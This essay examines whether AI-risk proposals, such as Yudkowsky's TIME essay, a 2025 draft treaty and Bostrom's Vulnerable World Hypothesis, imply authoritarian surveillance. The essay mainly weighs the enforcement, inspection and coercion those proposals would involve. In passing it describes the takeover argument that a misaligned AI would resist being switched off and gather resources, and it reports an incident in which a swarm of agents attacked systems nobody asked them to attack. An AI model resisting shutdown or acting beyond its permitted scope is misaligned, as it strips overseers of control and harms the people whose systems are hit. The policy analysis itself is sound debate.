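# Do AI-Risk Proposals Imply Authoritarian Surveillance? Yudkowsky's TIME Essay, Bostrom's Vulnerable World and Compute Governance

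## What the charge of authoritarianism says

At the DealBook Summit in New York on 18 November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs for new AI models. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied on the same panel that enforcing such a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hendrycks used to favour narrow technical rules, but turned to what he called "a more blunt intervention" because AI companies had blocked those rules for years (Constantin, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, 2026). His pause would still let companies train narrow models, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, and sell access to models they already had.

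Critics often charge that proposals to prevent an AI catastrophe would need a surveillance state, a world government, or both, and Hodak's answer is a short form of that charge. Critics most often cite three examples. The first is a March 2023 TIME essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike. The second is Nick Bostrom's paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), which describes a monitoring device that everyone would wear around the neck. The third is compute governance, a family of proposals, most of them from 2023 or later, to track the chips that AI needs and inspect the buildings that house them.

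### Background

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s. Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Both worry mainly about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental work. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gathered arguments that Yudkowsky and others had made for years, as Goertzel (2026) recalls in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

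The core argument is that developers train an AI by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, rather than writing its aims into it directly, and have no reliable way to check what aims result. An AI whose aims differed from those of its makers would have reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, since both help with almost any aim. If it were also much better than people at planning, persuading and breaking into computers, people might get no chance to correct the mistake. Goertzel, who has long worked on general AI, calls the thesis of the 2025 book "extremely incorrect", and many other researchers also reject it.

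A training run is the computation that produces a model. Compute is both the processing power used to train or run AI and the chips that supply it. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on a chip. The largest runs occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months, in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town. A finished model, however, is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. Much of the dispute over surveillance depends on this difference, because a government can watch a few large buildings far more easily than every disk that might hold a copy.

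### Why the charge matters more in 2026

Calls for restraint used to come mostly from outside the AI companies. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of those companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI could soon automate AI research and then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. The signatories said the world lacks the tools to slow that process and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. In September, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. One reason he gave was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. According to *AI's most powerful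 CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

None of this amounts to agreement on a ban. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei complained that people in 2023 and 2024 had "called for extreme actions" without the evidence to justify them. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legal speed limits but described a halt or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". President Trump rejected the September calls for more oversight, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, so the question of what enforcement would involve now applies to a bill in Congress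 as well as to essays.

### The charge as an argument

Critics seldom set the charge out in steps. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. The proposals must prevent a forbidden act everywhere, because one violation could be fatal.
2. Prevention that reliable needs close monitoring, and force against those who refuse.
3. Such powers are authoritarian, or would become so.

Haldar makes a fuller version of Hodak's argument in *AI doomers will doom us*, an undated video script aimed at Yudkowsky and at Bostrom's 2014 book. Haldar argues that inspectors would need to enter datacenters everywhere, and that chips would have to report suspicious training runs. Because people could also train AI on ordinary processors, the authorities would have to police all computation and forbid encryption. They would need watchers in every chip factory, and would have to track industry, consumption and electricity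 use to find hidden factories. Haldar concludes that the body holding these powers would be outside democratic control and would soon use them against other technologies it judged dangerous.

The demand for a ban without gaps drives the escalation. Anyone who thinks that a single superintelligence could end human life has a reason to make that demand. A limit on the speed of AI development can tolerate more gaps. In a passage that ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes, Amodei argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and he compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles. A country that cheated slightly on a missile cap gained a few missiles. The comparison is weaker if a country cheats by letting an AI improve itself, since a small violation might then grow quickly,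 but a speed limit can still tolerate some violations that a total ban cannot.

Whether reliable prevention requires close monitoring depends on how hard the forbidden act is to hide. Haldar is right that ordinary processors can train AI, but they are much slower, so the largest training runs would need far more of them, and a warehouse full of ordinary processors is no easier to conceal than one full of specialised chips. The worry is stronger over the long term. If better methods make it possible to train dangerous models in ever smaller runs, the threshold for forbidden runs has to fall towards what can be done on equipment owned by universities, small firms and eventually individuals.

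Exceptions also complicate enforcement. Hendrycks would let companies train narrow models, which makes his pause less costly, but an inspector would then have to know what a datacenter is computing, not just how much.

### Three things that "imply" can mean

The claim that a proposal implies a surveillance state can mean that its author advocates one, that the proposal cannot work without one, or that it makes one more likely. Haldar moves between all three meanings within a few paragraphs, saying that the "doomers" are *arguing for* an all-seeing police state, that enforcement *would take* such a state, and that the new body *will* go on to other technologies. People who answer the charge often pick whichever meaning is easiest to refute.

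The evidence for whether an author advocates surveillance is the text, including any conditions it sets and whether it recommends a measure or only describes it. Hodak's remark is about what a pause would need, whatever Hendrycks might wish, and does not accuse Hendrycks of advocating surveillance.

The claim that a proposal requires surveillance of private life is partly an engineering claim. Testing it takes evidence about chips, power supplies, hidden datacenters and how evaders could escape notice. One workable method of enforcement that leaves private life alone would refute it. Whether the proposal's advocates like or dislike surveillance has no bearing on whether such a method exists.

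The likelihood of abuse is harder to settle. The evidence is mostly historical and covers what agencies with comparable powers did with them, whether they widened their reach, and how often legislatures took powers back. The risk of abuse under an AI treaty also has to be compared with the risks without one, which include governments using powerful AI to watch their own citizens. A critic has to show that the proposal makes matters worse than they would otherwise be, and a defender who invokes this comparison has to show the opposite.

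### Surveillance, coercion and authoritarian rule

"Surveillance" covers activities that affect people very differently. Surveillance of persons means monitoring what individuals do, say or store. Inspection of facilities means monitoring factories, datacenters and sales of equipment. States also gather intelligence on one another through satellites, intercepted messages and spies, with or without a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union checked compliance with their 1972 missile limits mainly by satellite, with no inspectors on each other's soil. These categories overlap, because a register of chip sales becomes a record of persons once private individuals buy chips, and a state that intercepts messages to find a foreign datacenter will read some private messages.

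Authoritarian rule here means power that the governed cannot check or remove. The usual checks are courts, elections, a free press and a legislature that controls the budget. Coercion alone, however harsh, does not make a law authoritarian, because all law involves coercion. Even a tax office or a food inspector can call on the courts and ultimately the police. A mild law may still be authoritarian if nobody outside the office that applies it can overrule that office.

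Banking rules show how the definitions work. A bank that checks a customer's identity carries out surveillance of persons by order of the state. In the United States, it must also report suspicious transactions to the Treasury and may not tell the customer. The secrecy weakens one safeguard, since people cannot contest a report they don't know about. But Congress can repeal the law and courts can hear cases under it, so the arrangement is intrusive without being authoritarian.

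Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure nuclear material at sites that a state has declared, and leave seals and cameras behind. They cannot arrest anyone, but the agency's board can report a breach to the UN Security Council. Haldar cites the control of nuclear weapons as a grave risk that humanity has handled well, apparently without noticing that this control relies partly on inspectors. The example also poses some difficulty for Haldar's opponents, because the inspectors' powers grew. After the Gulf War of 1991, it emerged that Iraq had pursued a secret weapons programme while its declared sites passed inspection. Because the narrower inspections had failed, the agency adopted a protocol in 1997 that gave inspectors access to more sites, though not to people's homes.

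A camera in every home would be the most complete form of surveillance of persons. An elected parliament could order it and a later one could remove the cameras, so by the letter of the definition it would not be authoritarian. But whoever watched the footage would see opposition meetings, sources visiting journalists and plans for strikes, and monitoring on that scale would weaken people's ability to remove a government. This is the best reason for including the words "or would become so" in the charge, and it applies much more to surveillance of persons than to inspection of a datacenter.

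### Four questions for each proposal

The definitions lead to four questions to ask about the TIME essay, Bostrom's paper and compute governance. The Sanders–Casar bill and Amodei's embedded evaluators give a first idea of how much the answers can differ.

Amodei's proposal and the bill would both involve inspecting facilities. Amodei's evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and would look at how a company trains and safeguards its models. The bill would give a new Department of Artificial Intelligence complete access to AI labs' digital and physical infrastructure, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). But the bill would also forbid anyone to possess a system with one of six listed traits, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026)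 points out. To enforce that ban strictly against people who keep copies at home, officials would have to search private computers.

One objection concerns who decides. Wilkins writes that the bill would give the department's secretary total authority to define "advanced" AI, with a threshold that could change as the technology did. Amodei's plan begins with companies voluntarily admitting evaluators, which avoids giving one official too much power but invites the complaint that companies have too much. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's own company is winning the race.

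*What force is used, and against whom?* A fine on a company, a prison term for an engineer and a missile aimed at a building in another country are all coercion, but they differ in most other ways. The Sanders-Casar bill provides for up to 20 years in prison, and its criminal penalties would cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, wants an AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, but opposes the bill because he thinks it goes too far.

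A world authority's power would be harder to end than an American statute, which Congress can repeal. No electorate could vote the authority out, so its members would depend on a right to withdraw. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members withdraw on three months' notice, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was doing so. A ban that must never fail can hardly allow withdrawal, but without that right, states would be accepting a power they could not later remove.

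## Yudkowsky's TIME essay: a worldwide ban backed by force

TIME published Yudkowsky's essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* at the end of March 2023. An open letter had just asked AI companies to pause their largest training runs for at least six months, and Yudkowsky thought this was far too little. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and cap the computing power anyone may use in a training run, lowering the cap over the years as training methods became more efficient. Countries would make agreements to stop the banned work from moving abroad and track every GPU sold. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, governments should fear war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Nuclear-armed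 allies, he wrote, should state openly that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that they would accept some risk of such an exchange to make large training runs less likely.

Yudkowsky's ban also binds governments, including their armies and spy agencies, which counts somewhat against the charge of authoritarianism. A government that banned private AI and kept its own would gain a powerful means of controlling its citizens, and Yudkowsky rules that out. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* quotes the essay as saying "No exceptions for governments and militaries", while a forum copy has "No exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries". The difference matters little, since the ceiling already applies to "anyone".

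### What the essay specifies

Nearly everything Yudkowsky wants governments to monitor is a building or equipment. He does not propose monitoring what individuals do, say or store. His closest proposal is "Track all GPUs sold", which taken literally includes the graphics cards in gaming computers and would create a register of many millions of private buyers. He probably meant datacenter chips, but he does not exempt consumer cards.

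Yudkowsky does not say who would run the regime. The essay mentions "multinational agreements" and "allied nuclear countries", and it would permit an airstrike if "intelligence says" a cluster is under construction. Intelligence agencies can be wrong. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of weapons that did not exist, and a datacenter built for weather forecasting can look from above much like one built for AI. He gives the accused country no hearing, names nobody who could review the decision, and does not say what would end the moratorium. He later recalled that TIME gave him one day to write the piece, and a magazine essay can't be expected to specify every institution. Still, these omissions leave open whether anyone could check the power he wants to create.

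The force Yudkowsky describes is between states. A strike on a rogue datacenter might kill the people inside, and many others might die if the country retaliated, even though their government had never accepted the ban. He doesn't say how a member country would treat its own citizens who broke the rules, but presumably it would prosecute them.

### The nuclear reading

Vice's headline presents Yudkowsky's acceptance of a risk of nuclear war as a preference for it. The essay partly supports that reading, because he ranks extinction by AI as worse than nuclear war. Many people would agree with that ranking in the abstract, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but they dispute his premise that a sufficiently powerful AI, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone. If he is right, developing such an AI is practically the same as causing extinction, and the headline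 is close to accurate. A reader who thinks the danger is remote will see the essay as Vice describes it later in the article, as a request to fear a hypothetical catastrophe more than a nuclear war that enforcing his ban might cause.

Yudkowsky replied on Twitter that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons. He said the airstrike would be conventional, and the nuclear risk was that the other side might retaliate. He wanted governments to announce the threat well in advance. In his view, both world wars began because countries had not made clear what they would fight over. In a podcast interview before the essay, however, he had imagined a world in which the United States and China had signed a treaty that provided for using nuclear weapons. A commenter on his 2026 essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, quoted his retraction, in which he wrote "I recant and apologize" and said he had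 been speaking off the cuff and did not endorse the idea as policy.

In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky objects to opponents who quote him as calling for "bombing datacenters", words he never used. His complaint is only partly fair, because an airstrike is a bombing. But the phrase omits his conditions that governments strike only to protect a ban already in force, and only if diplomacy has failed.

### Lawful force and countries that never signed

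Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He argues that private violence could not stop AI, since other people would replace any researcher or executive and other companies would buy the chips of any firm that closed. He concludes that only a rule that applies everywhere could work. He also thinks that state force differs in kind from private violence because people can learn the rules and avoid punishment by following them, as they do when they pay their taxes. He wants the force behind an AI ban to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

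This is a good answer to anyone who reads the TIME essay as encouragement to terrorists, but a weaker one to the charge of authoritarianism. Dictatorships can also enforce clear rules predictably, and Yudkowsky accepts that predictable force may be "terribly unjust". One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but saw no adequate argument that states supply it, and pointed to governments that make exceptions to their own rules.

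The comparison with tax also works best inside a country, where voters can replace the people who set the tax. A country outside the agreement can foresee the airstrike, but can avoid it only by obeying rules that other governments wrote. Some defenders of the TIME essay called its proposal an ordinary international treaty "with teeth". Critics in a forum discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* answered that it went much further. One called it "an unprecedented sanctioning of force", noting that no agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons had included anything similar. Yudkowsky largely conceded the point, agreeing that most treaties bind only those who sign them and that a declared intention to strike outsiders would be "extraordinary". But he argued that a ban requiring every country's consent would fail as soon as one refused.

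### Osirak, Iran and the non-proliferation precedent

Yudkowsky's precedent was Israel's destruction of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in June 1981. He argued that without the strike, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The same critic thought Israel was right to attack but did not consider the strike a precedent, because it was unlawful and no treaty had authorised it.

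The critic has the stronger legal argument. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter, though it imposed no sanctions. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections of the reactor, while Israel had never joined. So a state outside the treaty attacked one inside it, which is nearly the reverse of what Yudkowsky proposed. The attack's practical results were also mixed, because Iraq lost the reactor but then secretly built up a larger uranium programme that inspectors missed.

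The strikes of June 2025 are a closer match. Israel attacked many of Iran's nuclear facilities, and nine days later the United States launched airstrikes on targets including the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. The day before Israel's first attack, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its obligations. But the Security Council had not authorised force, and Iran responded to the strikes by suspending cooperation with the inspectors. A regime that relies on both inspections and airstrikes may lose the inspections if it carries out the strikes.

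Both cases support a limited version of the analogy. States sometimes use force against facilities they consider intolerable, so the idea has precedent, but non-proliferation law is not based on a right to use such force.

Yudkowsky also uses nuclear weapons to answer the charge that a ban on superintelligence would need "a worldwide tyranny". In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he writes that sceptics in the 1940s and 1950s made the same prediction about stopping nuclear proliferation, but governments then slowed it for decades without making everyone on Earth answer to the Atomic Energy Agency. This is the best historical evidence for his side. However, India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea built them after leaving it. The world has survived these four exceptions, but Yudkowsky thinks a single superintelligence would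 be fatal. The precedent therefore shows that governments can make a dangerous technology rare without a police state, but it is much weaker evidence that they can prevent one entirely.

### The draft agreement of 2025

Two months after Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book appeared, their institute's governance team published a treaty text that fills many of the gaps in the TIME essay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. Because people already have copies of many large models, the draft would let them keep using those models but would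 cap further training of them at 10²³ FLOP.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Running at full capacity, 16 chips would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Few individuals own that much hardware. Governments would also make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of AI chips, a much milder requirement than tracking all GPUs sold.

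Under the draft, an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would set policy by consensus, and each country could veto decisions of the technical body beneath it. The two could also amend the agreement for every member, while other countries could only recommend amendments, which the council could ignore. For a voter in Brazil or Kenya, this comes close to a power that the governed can neither check nor remove, though it would extend only to AI. Most governments tolerate a similar privilege for five countries on the UN Security Council, but they did not have to put a major industry under its supervision.

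Scher and colleagues are more explicit about force than Yudkowsky was. Under their draft, any member with "credible evidence" that a state or company is working towards superintelligence could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or destroy its facilities, whether or not the target had joined. Except in emergencies, members would first have to try sanctions and appeals to the Security Council. They could not use an attack as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime, and the attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping. These limits improve on Yudkowsky's "if intelligence says". But the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so the evidence would be easy to supply. The Executive Council would review each attack afterwards, but it acts by consensus, so the United States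 and China could presumably each block a finding against itself.

A member could withdraw on 12 months' notice. Before leaving, it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it could still be attacked if it resumed the forbidden work. These conditions remove most of the value of the right to leave. Scher and colleagues admit that the conditions go beyond what they found in earlier treaties. They expect the halt to last perhaps decades and suggest that it might end once researchers had a years-long record of making AI systems safe, but they do not specify the exact test.

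### Monitoring researchers

The most important addition for the charge of surveillance is a restriction on what research people may do. The TIME essay would respond to better training methods by lowering the ceiling on computing power. Scher and colleagues would restrict the research that produces those methods, including work on more efficient training, on training spread across many sites and on faster AI chips. Members could not permit prohibited research or assist it by funding, teaching or publishing. Applied work, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

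To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work in neighbouring fields, and could monitor their employment. Auditors might work inside selected organisations. Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with relevant researchers and penalised violations. A footnote suggests that governments explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

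This is surveillance of people, though it stops well short of watching everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 research staff and that the top AI conferences draw about 70,000 attendees. They want "non-invasive" methods, and they compare monitoring researchers' jobs to the work of an international centre that, from 1994, kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. But that centre offered scientists money and projects, whereas AI researchers would be questioned under a treaty that had ended their careers. They also cite the American rule that certain nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to describe the hydrogen bomb.

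Research that needs few chips would create pressure to watch more people. Scher and colleagues note that a new approach to AI might require only a handful of researchers and commonly available hardware. Datacenter inspections would not find such a group, but interviews, informers or reading the researchers' messages might. The draft does not propose reading messages, though a frightened government would be tempted to try it.

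Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse centralised chips and the tracking of researchers, but they argue that the present course carries "far greater" authoritarian risk, because whoever first controlled a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, could hold unrivalled power. This is a strong argument, but it assumes that someone could control a superintelligence, which Yudkowsky and the institute consider very unlikely with current methods. On their main view, the alternative to the ban is extinction, so the danger of a permanent dictatorship matters mainly if that view is wrong. Scher and colleagues also leave weaker measures out of the comparison, such as a limit on the speed of development, which might reduce both dangers with fewer drawbacks.

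### Sabotage without a ban

States might attack each other's datacenters even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI that could dominate it or escape control. Rivals would spy on the project, then corrupt its training data or hack its cooling systems, and bomb it as a last resort. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's nuclear stalemate, and say it already describes the leading powers' position. Burying datacenters would give little protection, since construction would take three to five times as long and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

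Hendrycks now wants a pause, but he was dismissive of one then. He and his colleagues wrote that a moratorium without verification would be "toothless" and that states would break treaties unless they faced the threat of force. Yudkowsky agrees with them on that last point. Their own strategy also involves a good deal of spying on people. They suggest collecting information on the professional activities of AI companies' scientists, and remark that a flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies' projects.

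If they are right, critics cannot blame the ban for all of the force and espionage in Yudkowsky's plan, because some would happen anyway. A treaty could even reduce the spying by giving states an agreed way to inspect. But mutual sabotage is narrower than the ban, since it targets projects that threaten the balance of power and would leave most AI alone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that sabotage would slow AI rather than halt it permanently, and that if companies learned to resist cyberattacks, only missiles would be left to deter them, a "dangerously unstable" position. Someone who wants a permanent halt therefore cannot rely on sabotage alone and needs something closer to the draft agreement, which has a wider reach.

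### What the essay implies

Yudkowsky advocated coercion between states, even at some risk of nuclear war, and readers who find that appalling have not misunderstood him. He did not advocate a surveillance state or a world government, so the charge that his proposal implies authoritarian surveillance fails in the first sense of "imply".

The charge is stronger as a claim about what his ban would require. Inspections of facilities and ordinary espionage could probably enforce a moratorium of a few years, but an indefinite ban would have to remain effective as training methods improved. Governments could keep lowering the limit on computing power, which would eventually cover private computers, or they could restrict research, which would mean monitoring researchers. The institute chose to restrict research, partly to avoid monitoring consumer computers. A lasting ban therefore does seem to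 require some surveillance of people, though only within one profession for as long as the research restrictions hold. It would also need a coalition strong enough to overrule countries that didn't help write the rules, though such a coalition would govern far less than a world government.

Whether the ban would make authoritarian rule more likely depends on safeguards missing from the TIME essay, and on how much power AI would otherwise give to governments and companies. The draft agreement has some of those safeguards, but the two governments most able to abuse its powers would also judge whether they had abused them.

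## Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis and its surveillance scenario

Yudkowsky demanded a particular policy for AI, while Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* examines more generally what governments would have to be able to do if some future invention made it easy to devastate civilization. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball through luck rather than care.

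### Easy nukes

To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines that physics had made nuclear bombs easy to build. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object had been enough.

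Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If he convinced the US government to close every physics department, the expelled students would wonder why, some would work it out, and scientists abroad would make the discovery independently. After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, and enforce the ban with informants, home raids and summary executions. Bostrom calls this "the optimistic scenario". In the pessimistic one, law and order collapse and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

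The police state in Bostrom's story therefore develops without anyone planning it. This affects his later argument, because he compares surveillance that governments prepare in calm times with both what they might do in a panic and the freedoms people have now.

### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make it "extremely likely" that civilization will be devastated, unless the world moves far enough away from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is roughly the present state of the world, and Bostrom defines it by three features:

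1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from committing a crime, even one that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

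"Devastation" means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.25 billion people, and as a share of the population it is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza. Bostrom doesn't claim to know whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

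Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million of the world's 8.3 billion people is 8,300. If each successful attack killed a million people, about 1,250 attacks would pass the threshold for deaths, so roughly one attacker in seven would have to succeed. If each killed 100,000, even 8,300 successful attacks would fall short, although the economic damage might still count as devastation.

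Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by how the devastation comes about:

- **Type-1 ("easy nukes"):** individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction, and some of them want to.
- **Type-2a ("safe first strike"):** powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to do something devastating. An example is a nuclear standoff in which whoever attacks first escapes retaliation.
- **Type-2b ("worse global warming"):** very many people each gain a little from an action that does a little harm, and the harm adds up.
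- **Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"):** a technology has a hidden danger, and even careful, cooperative people set it off by accident.

### Why policing and global governance remain

Bostrom looks for a remedy that would work whatever the black ball turned out to be. He rejects the alternatives as general remedies because each would fail in some cases, though he thinks several are worth using.

Bostrom considers stopping all technological development "exceedingly unpromising". It would require an end to almost all invention everywhere, and he would count permanent stagnation as a catastrophe in itself. He favours slowing particular lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, while speeding up protective ones. This gains time, but it doesn't help if destruction remains easier than defence. Restricting materials works for enriched uranium but would fail if a weapon could be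 made from something as common as glass.

Bostrom argues that changing people's motives would do little against Type-1 threats. Because he does not know how destructive a future weapon would be, he treats it as about equally likely that one person could kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million or a billion. Halving the number of would-be attackers helps only where the whole group could devastate civilization but half of it could not. Few cases fall in that range, so he estimates that halving the group would reduce the risk by 5 or 10 per cent. Deterrence fails because some attackers don't mind dying or going to prison.

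That leaves preventive policing for individuals and global governance for states. Some dangers would call for both, because a government might decline to police its own people. Ruling out the other options depends heavily on demanding a single remedy for all dangers. Someone who accepted a different defence for each danger could stop much earlier, choosing vaccines for one and export controls for another.

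### The High-tech Panopticon

To illustrate how intensive preventive policing could become, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's movements and the objects nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station", who can question the wearer or send an inspector, the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can monitor them, which includes most buildings and cars. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and both people and AI supervise the officers. The state would not need to break encryption, since the cameras would record what everyone typed and read. Bostrom says in a note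 that he chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how governments could use such a system.

Bostrom suggests that if the yearly cost fell to around US$140 per person, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He doesn't say which measure of GDP he means. In 2019, tags for 7.7 billion people would have cost about $1.08 trillion a year. That was 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates (about $88 trillion), but 0.8 per cent at purchasing power parity (about $135 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The claim was therefore true only at purchasing power parity, a doubtful measure for cameras and chips that sell at similar prices everywhere. Growth and inflation have since brought the figure slightly below 1 per cent at market rates too. The $140 is only an example, and he doesn't break down the equipment and staff costs.

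Without universal monitoring, frightened governments might lock people up in advance. Bostrom predicts that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,300 plotters, that would mean 830,000 innocent prisoners. As a possible substitute, he mentions requiring only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" to wear the tags.

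### The disputed passages

The passage that sounds most authoritarian concerns a biological weapon so powerful that one use could kill billions. Bostrom writes that a state which refused to monitor its citizens continuously, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, would be a "delinquent member of the international community". Defenders point out that he is discussing one extreme case. He also allows for alternatives to surveillance, as long as they would prevent misuse almost perfectly.

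Bostrom also writes that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one superpower became strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. The rest of the world could neither check nor remove such a power, so this would be authoritarian rule. Bostrom asks here only what would prevent devastation, and he leaves open whether such rule would be legitimate.

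Bostrom comes closest to advocacy in a third passage, where he argues that governments may have to build a surveillance system before they know of any weapon that requires it. Instructions for making such a weapon could spread within hours or days, while the system would take years to build. Governments could keep it on standby, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", and he admits that this carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate it. To reduce the risk, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system could operate, and letting officials see only what they need. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might even make totalitarianism less likely, by preventing a cruder one begun in a crisis. But if the project did increase the danger overall, he writes, "it might be worth accepting that risk".

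Bostrom's defenders point out that he offers a pro tanto reason, one that other reasons can outweigh, for stronger surveillance and global governance, and that he gives "no judgment about the overall balance". He suggests starting with biotechnology by tracking key materials, checking who buys them and running background checks on some laboratory staff. He would also monitor scientists inside laboratories, which is surveillance of people, though only at work and in one field. He warns that such measures would cover only some dangers, perhaps temporarily, and that fundamental changes in policing and global governance may be the only general solution.

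### Can he leave out the costs?

Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and world governance because, he says, readers already know them. He lists the main ones in one paragraph: despots could protect themselves from rebellion, people with unpopular beliefs would have nowhere to hide, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative.

Bostrom can legitimately leave the drawbacks of these powers to others in principle, since a reason can be sound even when stronger ones oppose it. But he also concludes that people should now view these powers more favourably than they otherwise would, which follows only for readers who had already fully weighed the drawbacks. Many people know that surveillance threatens privacy, but fewer have considered that a global police state might itself kill on the scale of Bostrom's threshold. The Khmer Rouge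 caused the deaths of perhaps a fifth of Cambodia's population in under four years, until a neighbouring country invaded, and a world government would have no neighbours to stop it. In a note, Bostrom raises the related possibility that rulers would have less reason to keep their people alive if AI police could crush any revolt and robots could replace workers. He should have addressed a danger that large in the main argument.

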